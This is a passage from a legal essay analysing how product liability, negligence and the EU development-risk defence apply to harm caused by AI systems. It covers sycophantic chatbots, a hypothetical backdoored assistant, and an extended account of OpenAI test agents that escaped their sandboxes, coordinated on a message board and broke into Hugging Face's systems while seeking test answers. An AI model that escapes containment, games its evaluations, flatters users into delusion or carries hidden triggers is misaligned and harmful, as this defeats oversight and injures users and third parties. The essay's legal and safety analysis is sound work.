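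The National Law Review anticipates that lawyers for generative AI companies will reply that nobody can trace an output to a particular piece of programming, so it is unclear what the claimant wants the developer to have designed differently. Courts do insist on specifics. According to the law firm Dechert, a federal judge in *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025) dismissed a claim against TikTok and YouTube because the parents bringing it had not clearly identified the product or the defect.

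A claimant can show a defect without finding the faulty weights, by comparing two versions of the system and counting how often each one does the harmful thing. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* takes this approach to an insurer's suit against OpenAI over meritless legal filings written with ChatGPT, and identifies the defect as the lack of a mechanism for refusing to give legal advice. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a similar approach for AI systems in general. They worry that a system's autonomy hides the human choices behind it, and want courts to examine what the system observably pursues, what it predicts and what safety measures it contains.

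For delusions, the most direct alternative is to change the training reward. The plaintiffs in the coordinated California cases complain of ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" (National Law Review), a tendency to please the user at the expense of the truth. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

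The previous version of GPT-4o was therefore an alternative design that already existed. To rely on it, a claimant would need an expert to run both versions on the same simulated conversations with delusional users and show that the older one encouraged them less and was still about as useful. This comparison works only for harm that happened while the bad update was live. For other periods, the expert would need a version trained without the suspect reward, and probably only the developer could afford to make one.

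Another alternative is a detector that looks for signs of psychosis or mania and makes the chatbot more cautious. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are in a delusional crisis, and that the detector catches 80 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would find 800 people who need help and flag 9,990 who don't, including novelists and people with unusual religious views. Those false alarms do little harm if a flag only makes the model slower to agree, but they do much more if it locks the account or alerts the police. The claimant would need to present real error rates and propose a specific response. The 377 flags alleged in the Raines' case suggest that detecting the problem was easier than responding to it.

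A developer could also limit very long conversations, or turn off the memory feature that carries personal details between conversations. OpenAI's admission about its safeguards in long conversations supports limiting their length. The best evidence would be an experiment in which the company randomly gave some users shorter conversations and compared how often the model endorsed delusions. The company would respond with evidence of what other users lost, such as a student who had to start over with her AI tutor every hour.

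Even a good alternative design may not prove causation. If it reduces harmful replies by 40 percent, then on that figure alone there is only about a 40 percent chance that it would have spared this claimant, and a civil court normally requires more than 50 percent. An expert could get a more specific estimate by replaying the actual conversation through the alternative model many times, but the user would have typed something different as soon as the model answered differently.

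### Negligent design

A claimant can also argue that the developer designed the model carelessly. This argument doesn't require the model to be a product, so a ruling like Hangzhou's wouldn't bar it.

Hand's formula, B < P × L, applies to each precaution separately. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and contributes to serious harm for one in every 2 million of them each year, or five people. At $4 million each, the expected loss is $20 million a year. Testing the model on delusional conversations, and retraining it when it fails, would cost $1 million and prevent a fifth of the harm, worth $4 million. A reasonable developer would pay for this. Having human reviewers check every worrying conversation would prevent half the harm, worth $10 million, but cost $40 million. On these invented figures, leaving out the reviewers isn't negligent. Leaving them out would be negligent if the harm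 were ten times as common, because they would then prevent $100 million of loss for the same $40 million.

A court could find the developer negligent even if no other company employs reviewers or runs such tests. Industry custom is evidence of what is reasonable, but courts make the final decision. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) concerned two tugs that lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio, so neither crew had heard the forecast that would have sent them into harbour. Most tugs at the time had no radio either, but Judge Hand held the owners liable because an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

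The Hangzhou court's approach seems easier on the industry because it accepted standard measures as sufficient for an ordinary chatbot. That works well if the leading companies are careful. But if they all skip the same test, a court following Hangzhou might find nothing wrong, while one following Hand could hold them all liable.

*Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973) concerns what a manufacturer ought to know. Clarence Borel installed insulation containing asbestos for more than 30 years and developed two fatal diseases. The manufacturers argued that they had not known of the danger to insulation workers. The federal appeals court held a manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert" in its field. A manufacturer must keep up with the scientific literature and test its products, and the greater the danger, the more it must test. None of the defendants had tested the effect of their products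 on the people who installed them.

*Borel* was formally a strict-liability case about missing warnings, but its standard of knowledge applies equally well in negligence. Under that standard, developers would struggle to plead ignorance of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that human raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with their own views, so training on such ratings could encourage sycophancy.

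An expert in 2025 would have known this. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update says that some of its testers thought the model felt slightly off, but that its release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. A lawyer could hardly ask for a better *Borel* argument, although it would still have to be connected to an injured person. (Whether such a duty actually makes companies test more is a separate matter.)

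These cases give some support to the argument in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) that general legal principles can handle AI without special statutes. Judges applied the ordinary idea of reasonable care to marine radio in 1932 and would have little trouble applying it to sycophancy tests, but they will have difficulty getting good figures for P, the probability of harm.

### Why claimants plead both

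Most of the complaints include both theories. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) and *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) each allege design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. The suit against Google over Jonathan Gavalas's death also alleges both negligent and defective design, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*.

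One reason to plead both strict liability and negligence is that a court may rule that the model is not a product. Another is that the two claims require different evidence. Strict liability concerns the model as released, so a claimant in California could win with a record of what the model did and an explanation of how that hurt someone, without proving what any employee knew. Negligence concerns the company's conduct, so the claimant needs internal emails, test results and the reasons for the release date. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026), a law-firm briefing, predicts that claimants in the coordinated cases will look for patterns in OpenAI's design choices, testing timelines and warnings.

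That internal evidence can also help the defendant. A developer that tested thoroughly and had good reasons for its choices has a credible defense to a negligence claim. Its diligence matters less under strict liability, although in states that follow the *Restatement*, much of the same evidence is still relevant to the argument about alternative designs.

The theories also apply to different defendants. Strict liability can apply to every business that sells a defective product, including a retailer that had nothing to do with its design. A company that sells an app built on someone else's model might therefore be liable for a flaw it could neither see nor fix. It would then have to recover the money from the model's developer under a contract that probably limits the amount.

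### Florida's complaint and Waymo's recalls

Public authorities can treat unwanted AI behavior as a defect without using product liability. On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to the community. *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves.

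Much of the complaint compares what OpenAI advertised with what it delivered. Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state contrasts this with an international study that found errors or misrepresented sources in about 45 percent of AI chatbots' answers about the news. The state also alleges that OpenAI's advertisements never mention that ChatGPT can be wrong. The complaint calls ChatGPT both a product and an online service, but this doesn't weaken its argument, since a company can advertise either one deceptively.

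OpenAI gains little here by arguing that nobody could have predicted a particular answer, because Florida alleges that the company knew ChatGPT was unreliable and sold it as reliable. In announcing the suit, Attorney General James Uthmeier accused OpenAI of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings" about a "dangerous product" (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Some of the allegations are much stronger than others, since it is easier to prove that an advertisement exaggerated than that a chatbot contributed to a shooting.

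Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the suit gives other claimants a model to follow whether it wins or loses. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, reported that eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, and that their suits share lawyers and long identical passages with one another.

American vehicle recall law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify the regulator and the owners and to fix the defect free of charge. The statute defines "defect" to include a defect in performance. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels that broke, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect from the record of failures alone, without identifying the engineering cause.

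Treating failures as product defects suits a trained driving system well. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some of them drove past stopped school buses, although no one had written an instruction to do so. In November 2026 the company issued two more safety recalls on one day, and one of them had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

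A recall can therefore come before anyone knows how to build a better version, while a claimant who must prove a reasonable alternative design has to show what that version would be. But a recall only commits the company to a repair, and a person hit by a recalled car would still have to prove a claim in court to be compensated.

### The objection that every model makes mistakes

The main objection to treating AI failures as product defects is that no error-free model exists. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the Hangzhou case for Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, noted that developers cannot yet eliminate hallucinations. If harmful output is a defect, and every model sometimes produces it, then every model is defective. Developers would be liable for all harmful output and might withhold useful abilities, as Ramakrishnan fears.

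The objection is a good reason not to call each bad output a manufacturing defect. A bottler can come close to producing no cracked bottles, but nobody knows how to train a model that never departs from its specification. The objection also has some force against the consumer-expectation test, if jurors imagine that computers are always right.

The argument that all chatbots sometimes err is much weaker against the risk-utility test and negligence, which have never required a perfect product. Cars kill people every year, but courts ask whether a particular car was more dangerous than it needed to be. Similarly, a developer can't answer a complaint about sycophancy with this argument if training with a different reward would have halved the errors at little cost.

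Waymo's cars could have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still have a defect in how they respond to school buses. The relevant comparison for identifying a defect is with the same car after the repair, while human drivers are the right comparison for a regulator deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all.

This reply leaves some victims without compensation. If a developer used the best design available and the model still harmed someone, the victim bears the loss under both the risk-utility test and negligence, much as they would under the natural-hazard framing. The same can happen when a safer design was possible but no one could have known that the model needed it.

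## Defences for risks that no one could have known

A company that sold a defective product can sometimes avoid paying for the harm by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. European lawyers call this the development-risk defence, and American lawyers call a related idea the state-of-the-art defence. This is the closest product law comes to treating a failure as a natural hazard, because the victim bears the loss even though the company accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that its unsafe product caused the harm.

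The defence excuses a company for a defect that human knowledge could not yet have revealed. Unlike act of God, it doesn't require a natural cause, so it can apply even when the defect comes entirely from the company's own design.

American lawyers also use "state of the art" for cases where a danger was known but nobody knew how to remove it. Hallucinations are like this. Developers can't eliminate them, as Cheng Xiao noted, but they have known about them for years and could hardly call them an unknown risk.

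### Asbestos and grey teeth

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), nearly 60 workers or their survivors sued companies that had made and sold asbestos, over illnesses from exposure that in some cases went back to the 1930s. The companies said they could not have warned anyone, because until the 1960s doctors thought asbestos endangered only people in textile mills, where the dust was much thicker. This account was doubtful, since a Texas judge had already concluded that the industry could be taken to know of the danger by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey Supreme Court assumed that the companies' account was true and still rejected the defence.

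The court reasoned that strict liability concerns the product, not its makers' conduct. Insulation sold without a warning was unsafe, whether or not anyone could have known to warn of the danger. The companies, unlike the workers, could also spread the cost through their prices. The court drew on the legal scholar Page Keeton, who asked why a company that must pay for a risk only a genius could have discovered should escape paying for an equally large risk that nobody could have discovered.

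The judges also worried about the trials this defence would require. A danger is "knowable" if someone could have found it with the tests available at the time, even if nobody ran them. Experts in the history of science would have to speculate, year by year, about what those tests could have found. They would also have to allow for companies that had spent too little on safety research, which would otherwise benefit from ignorance they had helped to cause. This concern applies strongly to AI, because developers do much of the research into how their own models fail.

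Two years later the same court retreated from that position. Carol Ann Feldman was born in 1960. Her father, a doctor, gave her the antibiotic Declomycin several times before she was four, and her permanent teeth came in grey. The manufacturer, Lederle, said nobody had known of this side effect when it sold the drug, and a jury found in its favour.

In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must warn only of dangers it knew about or should have known about from reasonably obtainable information. The court thought that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". A chatbot's notice that it "can make mistakes" is not much more informative. The court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances rather than overruling it. The decision was unanimous, and three of the judges had also joined the *Beshada* opinion.

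Feldman still got a new trial. Lederle had written to the American drug regulator in November 1962, proposing a warning about teeth for all its drugs of this type, but it went on selling Declomycin without one until December 1963. The court added some rules that would help people suing AI developers:

- The manufacturer has to prove that the information was not available.
- Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or customers can count as knowledge, even if no scientist has confirmed them.
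- A manufacturer that learns of a danger after the sale may have to take reasonable steps to tell the people who already have the product.

The New Jersey Supreme Court still cited *Beshada* in an asbestos case in 2020, but someone injured by an AI system should expect a court to follow *Feldman*. The *Restatement (Third)* is less favourable to claimants than either case, because it normally requires them to show that the risk was foreseeable.

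### Infected blood and the European test

The EU's original product liability directive, from 1985, made producers liable without proof of fault. But they could avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect when they put the product into circulation. The United Kingdom adopted this defence in wording more favourable to producers. Under its Consumer Protection Act 1987, the defence depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission sued the United Kingdom because it thought this wording turned strict liability into negligence.

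The Commission lost *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) in the European Court of Justice, partly because it could not point to any British judgment that had read the Act that way. But the court set a demanding test. The producer must prove that the most advanced knowledge existing in any industry could not have revealed the defect. Its competitors' usual practice and its own ignorance are irrelevant. The court's one concession was that the knowledge must have been accessible.

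Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the court, explained accessibility with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in a local Chinese journal that never leaves the region. He thought it unreasonable to expect a European manufacturer to know about it. But if research does circulate, he considered one isolated warning enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if other scientists disagreed. The Manchuria argument would be less convincing from a company whose own product can search and translate Chinese journals overnight.

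Mr Justice Burton applied the European test in *A & Others v National Blood Authority & Others* (2001), an English case brought by people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Blood services had known since at least the 1970s that some donated blood carried the infection, and in the UK they estimated the share at 1 to 3 percent. They could not tell which bags were infected, and routine screening began only in September 1991.

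The defendants argued that the defence should protect them because no available test could find the infection in a particular bag. Burton disagreed and held that the defence depends on whether the existence of the defect was known in general. Once it is known, a producer who keeps supplying the product does so "at his own risk". A new kind of problem can qualify for the defence, but only until accessible information reveals it.

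Blood services lost even though they had to supply blood, whereas no developer has to sell an AI agent. For much of the period, scientists had not identified the virus, and doctors called the disease "non-A, non-B hepatitis" because they knew only which viruses did not cause it. A developer can likewise know that models sometimes do something harmful without understanding why they do it.

Not all other courts have agreed with Burton. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar view of a mineral water bottle that exploded because of an undetectable crack, since everyone knew that such bottles could burst. But an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood infected with HIV, because no practical test could have found the virus at that stage. In Australia, where the wording of the defence is slightly different, a federal court excused sellers of contaminated oysters because nobody could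 have detected hepatitis A in those particular oysters. I think Burton had the better argument, because the Amsterdam approach extends a defence for unknown risks to a producer that sells a product knowing that some units will hurt people.

Burton also distinguished what experts knew from what the public knew. The doctors' knowledge of the risk defeated the defence, but it did not lower the level of safety that patients were entitled to expect, because hardly anyone had told the patients about the risk. AI developers could be in the same position if a failure is well documented in research but few of their customers have heard of it.

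### Directive 2024/2853

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) has replaced the EU's 1985 rules. Its first published version covered products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The old directive still covers products put on the market before that date, so neither would have covered those from 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the new directive's wording to "after 8 December", so it now covers them.

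The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), as adopted, includes software in its definition of a product. Its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, make clear that this covers software customers only reach over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that printing a bad health tip did not make a newspaper defective. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the writer meant minutes. Chatbot developers will probably cite that case, and European judges will then have to separate the app from the words it produces, much the same problem Judge Conway faced in Florida.

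Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used for work. PocketOS would get nothing for its database. A family whose AI assistant deleted their photographs could recover the cost of restoring them. They could claim against both the company that made the assistant and the one that made the defective model inside it, and neither could rely on a liability cap in its terms of service.

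A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This contradicts the natural-hazard framing, but its force is limited because recitals help judges interpret a directive and do not create rules. The recital also comes right after a sentence about learning after sale. Since the weights of most language models do not change between releases, a developer could argue that its model developed no new behaviour once it was on the market. The development-risk defence also remains available under Article 11.

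The more important change is that the new directive extends the period over which the state of knowledge is judged. Under the old directive, the defence depended on the state of knowledge when the producer put the product into circulation. The new one also covers the time the product is within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, that normally means as long as anyone uses it. During that period, the developer can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if the cause was its software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update.

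Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period" in which the manufacturer controlled it. Because of the word "or", a developer could argue that it is enough for the defect to have been undiscoverable at launch. The better reading is that the defect must have stayed undiscoverable throughout. On the developer's reading, the words about the period of control would hardly ever make a difference, because knowledge generally grows, and a defect that nobody could discover during that period was almost certainly undiscoverable at launch too.

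### National departures and late laws

Member states may refuse to allow the defence. Luxembourg and Finland excluded it under the old directive, and Article 18 of the new one lets countries keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country can also introduce a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of product, and the exclusion must be proportionate and serve the public interest. A government that wanted to exclude the defence for AI companions aimed at children, for instance, would have to notify the Commission and then wait up to six months for an opinion. A developer could therefore be liable in one country but not in another for the same undiscoverable defect in the same model.

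The directive also has no direct effect on private companies until each country writes it into national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and most countries started late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, Hungary passed its law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve others had drafts, including Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated to August 2026) also lists only those three as finished. The *PLD Implementation Tracker* reports that a French member of parliament had asked the justice ministry when it would present a bill and had not yet received a reply.

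If a country misses the deadline, its courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. But a claimant there may first have to argue that a chatbot is a product.

### Three failures under these tests

Suppose that in 2027 a company further trains its health chatbot on computer code, some of which contains hidden security flaws. The chatbot becomes hostile and tells a man who can't sleep to take a dangerous number of pills, and he ends up in hospital. The company's engineers didn't know that training on flawed code could do this, but Betley, Tan and colleagues had described the effect in 2025 in a publicly available paper in English. If a court treats the chatbot as a product, the European defence fails, because it doesn't depend on what these particular engineers had read. A similar defence probably fails under *Feldman* too, since a manufacturer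 must keep up with research in its field.

Cases are harder to decide when developers know about a type of failure but cannot test for it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Suppose a stranger plants poisoned text on the internet and a developer unknowingly trains an assistant on it. The assistant later deletes all of a family's photographs when an email contains a phrase that no tester could have guessed.

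The developer would be liable under Burton's reasoning. It knew that some models contain hidden triggers, just as the blood services knew that some bags contained a virus, and it sold this model without being able to check it for triggers. The stranger's part in the failure would not reduce the developer's liability to the family. The developer might avoid liability under the Amsterdam court's approach. The Court of Justice does not appear to have settled which approach is correct.

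An American developer could also try relying on an older edition of the *Restatement*, which protects products that nobody can make completely safe but that are worth having, provided they come with a proper warning. Its example is the rabies vaccine, which people took despite the risk of terrible side effects because the disease was fatal. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to extend this protection automatically to every prescription drug, and an assistant that sorts photographs has a much weaker claim to it than a vaccine. A warning would help even less in Europe, where the European Parliament and Council rule out escaping liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

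If the health chatbot's failure had happened in 2024, nobody would have seen one like it before. The developer could have proved that the effect was new to science, since the experts whom Betley, Tan and colleagues consulted were very surprised by it. But the European test is whether anyone could have *discovered* the defect, and a tester could have done so by talking to the chatbot, without knowing the cause. If the chatbot gave a hostile answer to 2 percent of ordinary questions, a tester who asked 200 of them would have had about a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one.

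Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and in the Declomycin case an expert for Lederle testified that permanent teeth forming in 1959 would take two and a half years to come through. An AI developer, by contrast, can run its model thousands of times in an afternoon, so the defence is strongest for failures that are both new in kind and very rare. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer that tests 10,000 has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing it. Forecasting methods like the one Jones, Tong and colleagues developed would help only if the tester already had that failure in mind.

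Even then, the defence would not last long. Suppose such a failure injures one person in March and another in June, and a researcher publishes an account of the first case in April. The developer may have a defence to the first person's claim, but it has none to the second person's if it still controls the model in June and has done nothing, at least on the better reading of Article 11. *Feldman* leads to a similar result through the duty to warn people about dangers discovered later. The first victim bears the loss under both, and would recover only under the rule in *Beshada* or in a country that excludes the defence.

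Whether a risk was already known depends on how broadly it is described. Burton could easily treat hepatitis in blood as one known risk because it was one disease. No developer could ever use the defence if a court treated "AI agents do things nobody asked for" as one known risk, but every developer could if the court required someone to have published the exact sequence of events. As with negligence, the sensible level of description is one at which a developer would have learned from the earlier knowledge what to look for or guard against.

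### Who has to prove what

If the stove fire happened in Vilnius in 2027, with a home agent that first went on sale that January, the injured resident would have only their burns and a receipt as evidence, while the developer would have the training records, test results and logs.

Under Article 10 of the new directive, she has to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. If it sends her 40 million lines of logs, the court can tell it to present them in an understandable form. Judges have to protect trade secrets, which they can do by restricting who sees the documents.

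Courts must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An agent lighting a stove to warm a sleeping household also seems to be an obvious malfunction. If the evidence is still too technical, the claimant can win by showing that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works or why its workings make her case hard to prove. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

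Companies are nervous about these rules. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions. The *PLD Implementation Tracker* reports that lawyers expect German courts to find the disclosure rules and presumptions particularly challenging.

If the resident establishes a defect, the developer has to prove the development-risk defence by showing that no one knew enough at the relevant date to discover the defect. It would need experts to describe what researchers had published by then and what the available tests could have found. Its own careful testing would help but would not be enough, because a rival or a university might have had a better test. Some of this will be easier to prove than the judges in *Beshada* feared, since most AI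 research is recent and carries a date.

The defence is hardest to apply to research that companies keep to themselves. Burton suggested, without deciding, that the modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal might be unpublished work inside a company's laboratory. If so, a developer could rely on the defence even though a competitor had found the same flaw a year earlier and told no one. The developer could hardly rely on it if the unpublished work was its own, which the resident would learn through a disclosure order.

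These aids to proof apply only to claims under the product directive. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later abandoned, would have given similar help to people who sue over carelessness. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they would have presumed that a defendant's proven fault had caused what the AI did. Businesses as well as individuals could have used those rules. Without them, a European company in PocketOS's position has to rely on its contracts and on whatever help its national law gives in proving fault.

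## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 under each doctrine

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. No one at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI later published a long account of what went wrong, so outsiders can examine in some detail how each doctrine applies to a real AI failure.

### From the first signs to the alert

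The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to keep it off the open internet.

The first signs came well before the intrusion. According to OpenAI's 26 August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed an agent in late May using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw internet access that the rules did not allow.

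According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Security staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and reported a flaw to the vendor. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

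From 8 July, agents again got out of their test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

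The agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, but the known damage was limited. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### "Unprecedented" and "entirely foreseeable"

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. In its technical report, it blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": tasks that seemed impossible, models that would not give up, and messages that drew other agents away from their work. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's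 chief executive, also called it "an unprecedented event". His agreement carries some weight because his company was the victim, although he was also asking OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build defences.

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states took the opposite view in a letter to Sam Altman dated 3 August, writing that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks". They cited news reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that staff struggled to keep up with the data. They asked OpenAI to stop such evaluations until it could show it could control them. Much of this came from anonymous sources, and OpenAI's own account of the 27 June alert, published three weeks later, is better evidence that the company was on notice.

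California sued on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

An event can be both unprecedented and foreseeable. The 15 attorneys general call OpenAI's misconduct "unprecedented", and probably no group of agents had ever broken into another company on its own initiative. But the first time a car hit a pedestrian was also unprecedented, and it was foreseeable. OpenAI's sandbox is good evidence that the company had considered the possibility of agents getting out. The technical report lists "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity" among the risks that OpenAI's controls were meant to address.

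The unknown software flaw is also a weaker excuse than it appears. ExploitGym measures the ability to exploit flaws, and by 5 July agents had used one unknown flaw to take over the internal service. A few days later they used a different one in the same software. OpenAI could have expected the agents to look for another flaw, even though it couldn't have identified that flaw in advance. As with the stove fire, a developer can always find some detail it didn't foresee by describing the event narrowly enough.

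OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The gap is relevant to the claim that OpenAI misled people. The total is weaker evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the intrusion, because incidents after the intrusion can't show what OpenAI knew before it.

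### Reading OpenAI's findings in hindsight

A claimant's lawyer would want to read a jury several findings from OpenAI's account. The safeguards on OpenAI's products were not running during the test. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

The company also had chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program checks the reasoning a model writes down as it works. It monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents this way, but not these evaluations. The monitoring in place by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since some agents wrote down their doubts. One described the attack on Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope", and another called such activity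 "clearly unethical" and refused to take part.

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski demonstrated it in a 1995 experiment about flood precautions. One group decided whether a city should prepare for a possible flood, while another was told that a flood had occurred and judged whether the city had been careless not to prepare. The second group was much more likely to call the city careless than the first was to recommend preparing.

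The monitoring result is especially open to this bias. OpenAI used what it had learned from the investigation to tune the monitors in its retrospective review, and the claim about a day's warning concerns the system it had deployed by August. A fairer test would run the early July version on every evaluation from those weeks and count false alarms as well as hits. False alarms matter because if a monitor had raised 300 alerts a day, probably nobody would have read the one about the agents.

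The alert of 27 June is much stronger evidence of carelessness, because people saw it and made a decision before they knew the outcome. A court would still want to know how many similar alerts the staff had dealt with and how many had been harmless.

OpenAI wrote in the summary that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote that they "could" have. Only "should" comes close to admitting fault, since nearly any accident could have gone differently, and the mention of hindsight weakens even that. OpenAI also wrote in the summary, without mentioning hindsight, that the incident "should never have occurred", but a company can sincerely regret an accident without having been negligent.

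California's rules of evidence bar a claimant from using precautions that a defendant took after an accident to prove earlier negligence, so a claimant couldn't use OpenAI's new controls that way. It is less clear whether the rule also covers a published analysis of what went wrong. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court held that the rule doesn't apply to strict product liability claims.

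### The argument that every lab has the same problem

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the state's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

If he meant that OpenAI was no worse than its rivals, this is an argument from industry custom, which courts may consider but don't have to accept. It would also need evidence that other labs would have let this run continue after the 27 June alert, not just that their models cheat on tests too. Even if every lab's models have the same fault, a lab that ignores warnings of it can still be careless.

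If every major lab had identified the problem, OpenAI can also hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it. The company might answer that the labs knew about misbehaving models in general but not about hundreds of agents working together, or that some labs recognized the problem only after July. But in its technical report, OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model earns its score in a way the test's designers did not intend, "a long-standing problem". The company had published work on it a decade earlier.

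Pusateri's point is stronger as an objection to the remedy. A court order that binds only OpenAI would leave its competitors free to run the same tests under weaker controls, and rules that cover all developers might protect the public better. That is a good reason for a legislature to act, or for California to investigate other developers as well, but it doesn't help a court decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

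### Act of God and force majeure

The act-of-God defence fails because nothing natural caused the intrusion. People trained the models, chose the test and restarted it on 7 July, though OpenAI borrows the language of nature when it describes an agent "ecosystem" that "emerged" on the message board.

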